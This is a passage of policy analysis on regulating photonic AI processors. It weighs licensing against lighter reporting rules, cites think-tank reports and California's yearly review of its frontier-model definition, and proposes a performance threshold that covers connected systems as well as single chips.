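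The case against regulating photonic processors is that they are slow, rare and mostly in research laboratories. A start-up might have nobody to handle licenses and registrations, and could move to a country with lighter rules. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, which discusses technology controls in general, argues that very broad restrictions may speed up Chinese self-reliance and weaken American companies without a clear gain in security.

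Reporting rules would cost a young industry less than licensing would. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers state laws on AI models, argues that required transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning could apply to hardware. California's Department of Technology must review its definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A similar yearly review of hardware definitions could bring fast optical processors under the rules before many were in use.

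A broad definition also needs a high minimum speed. A reporting rule that started at the H100's 2,000 TOPS and applied only to machines with changeable weights would exempt Lightmatter's processor, all of Lightelligence's current and planned PACE chips, and LightGen. It would cover the free-space machine that Lumai's researchers have proposed, if anyone built it at its calculated speed of 67,000 TOPS. Companies could still avoid the rule by selling many small processors that work as one, so the minimum would have to apply to connected systems as well as single chips.
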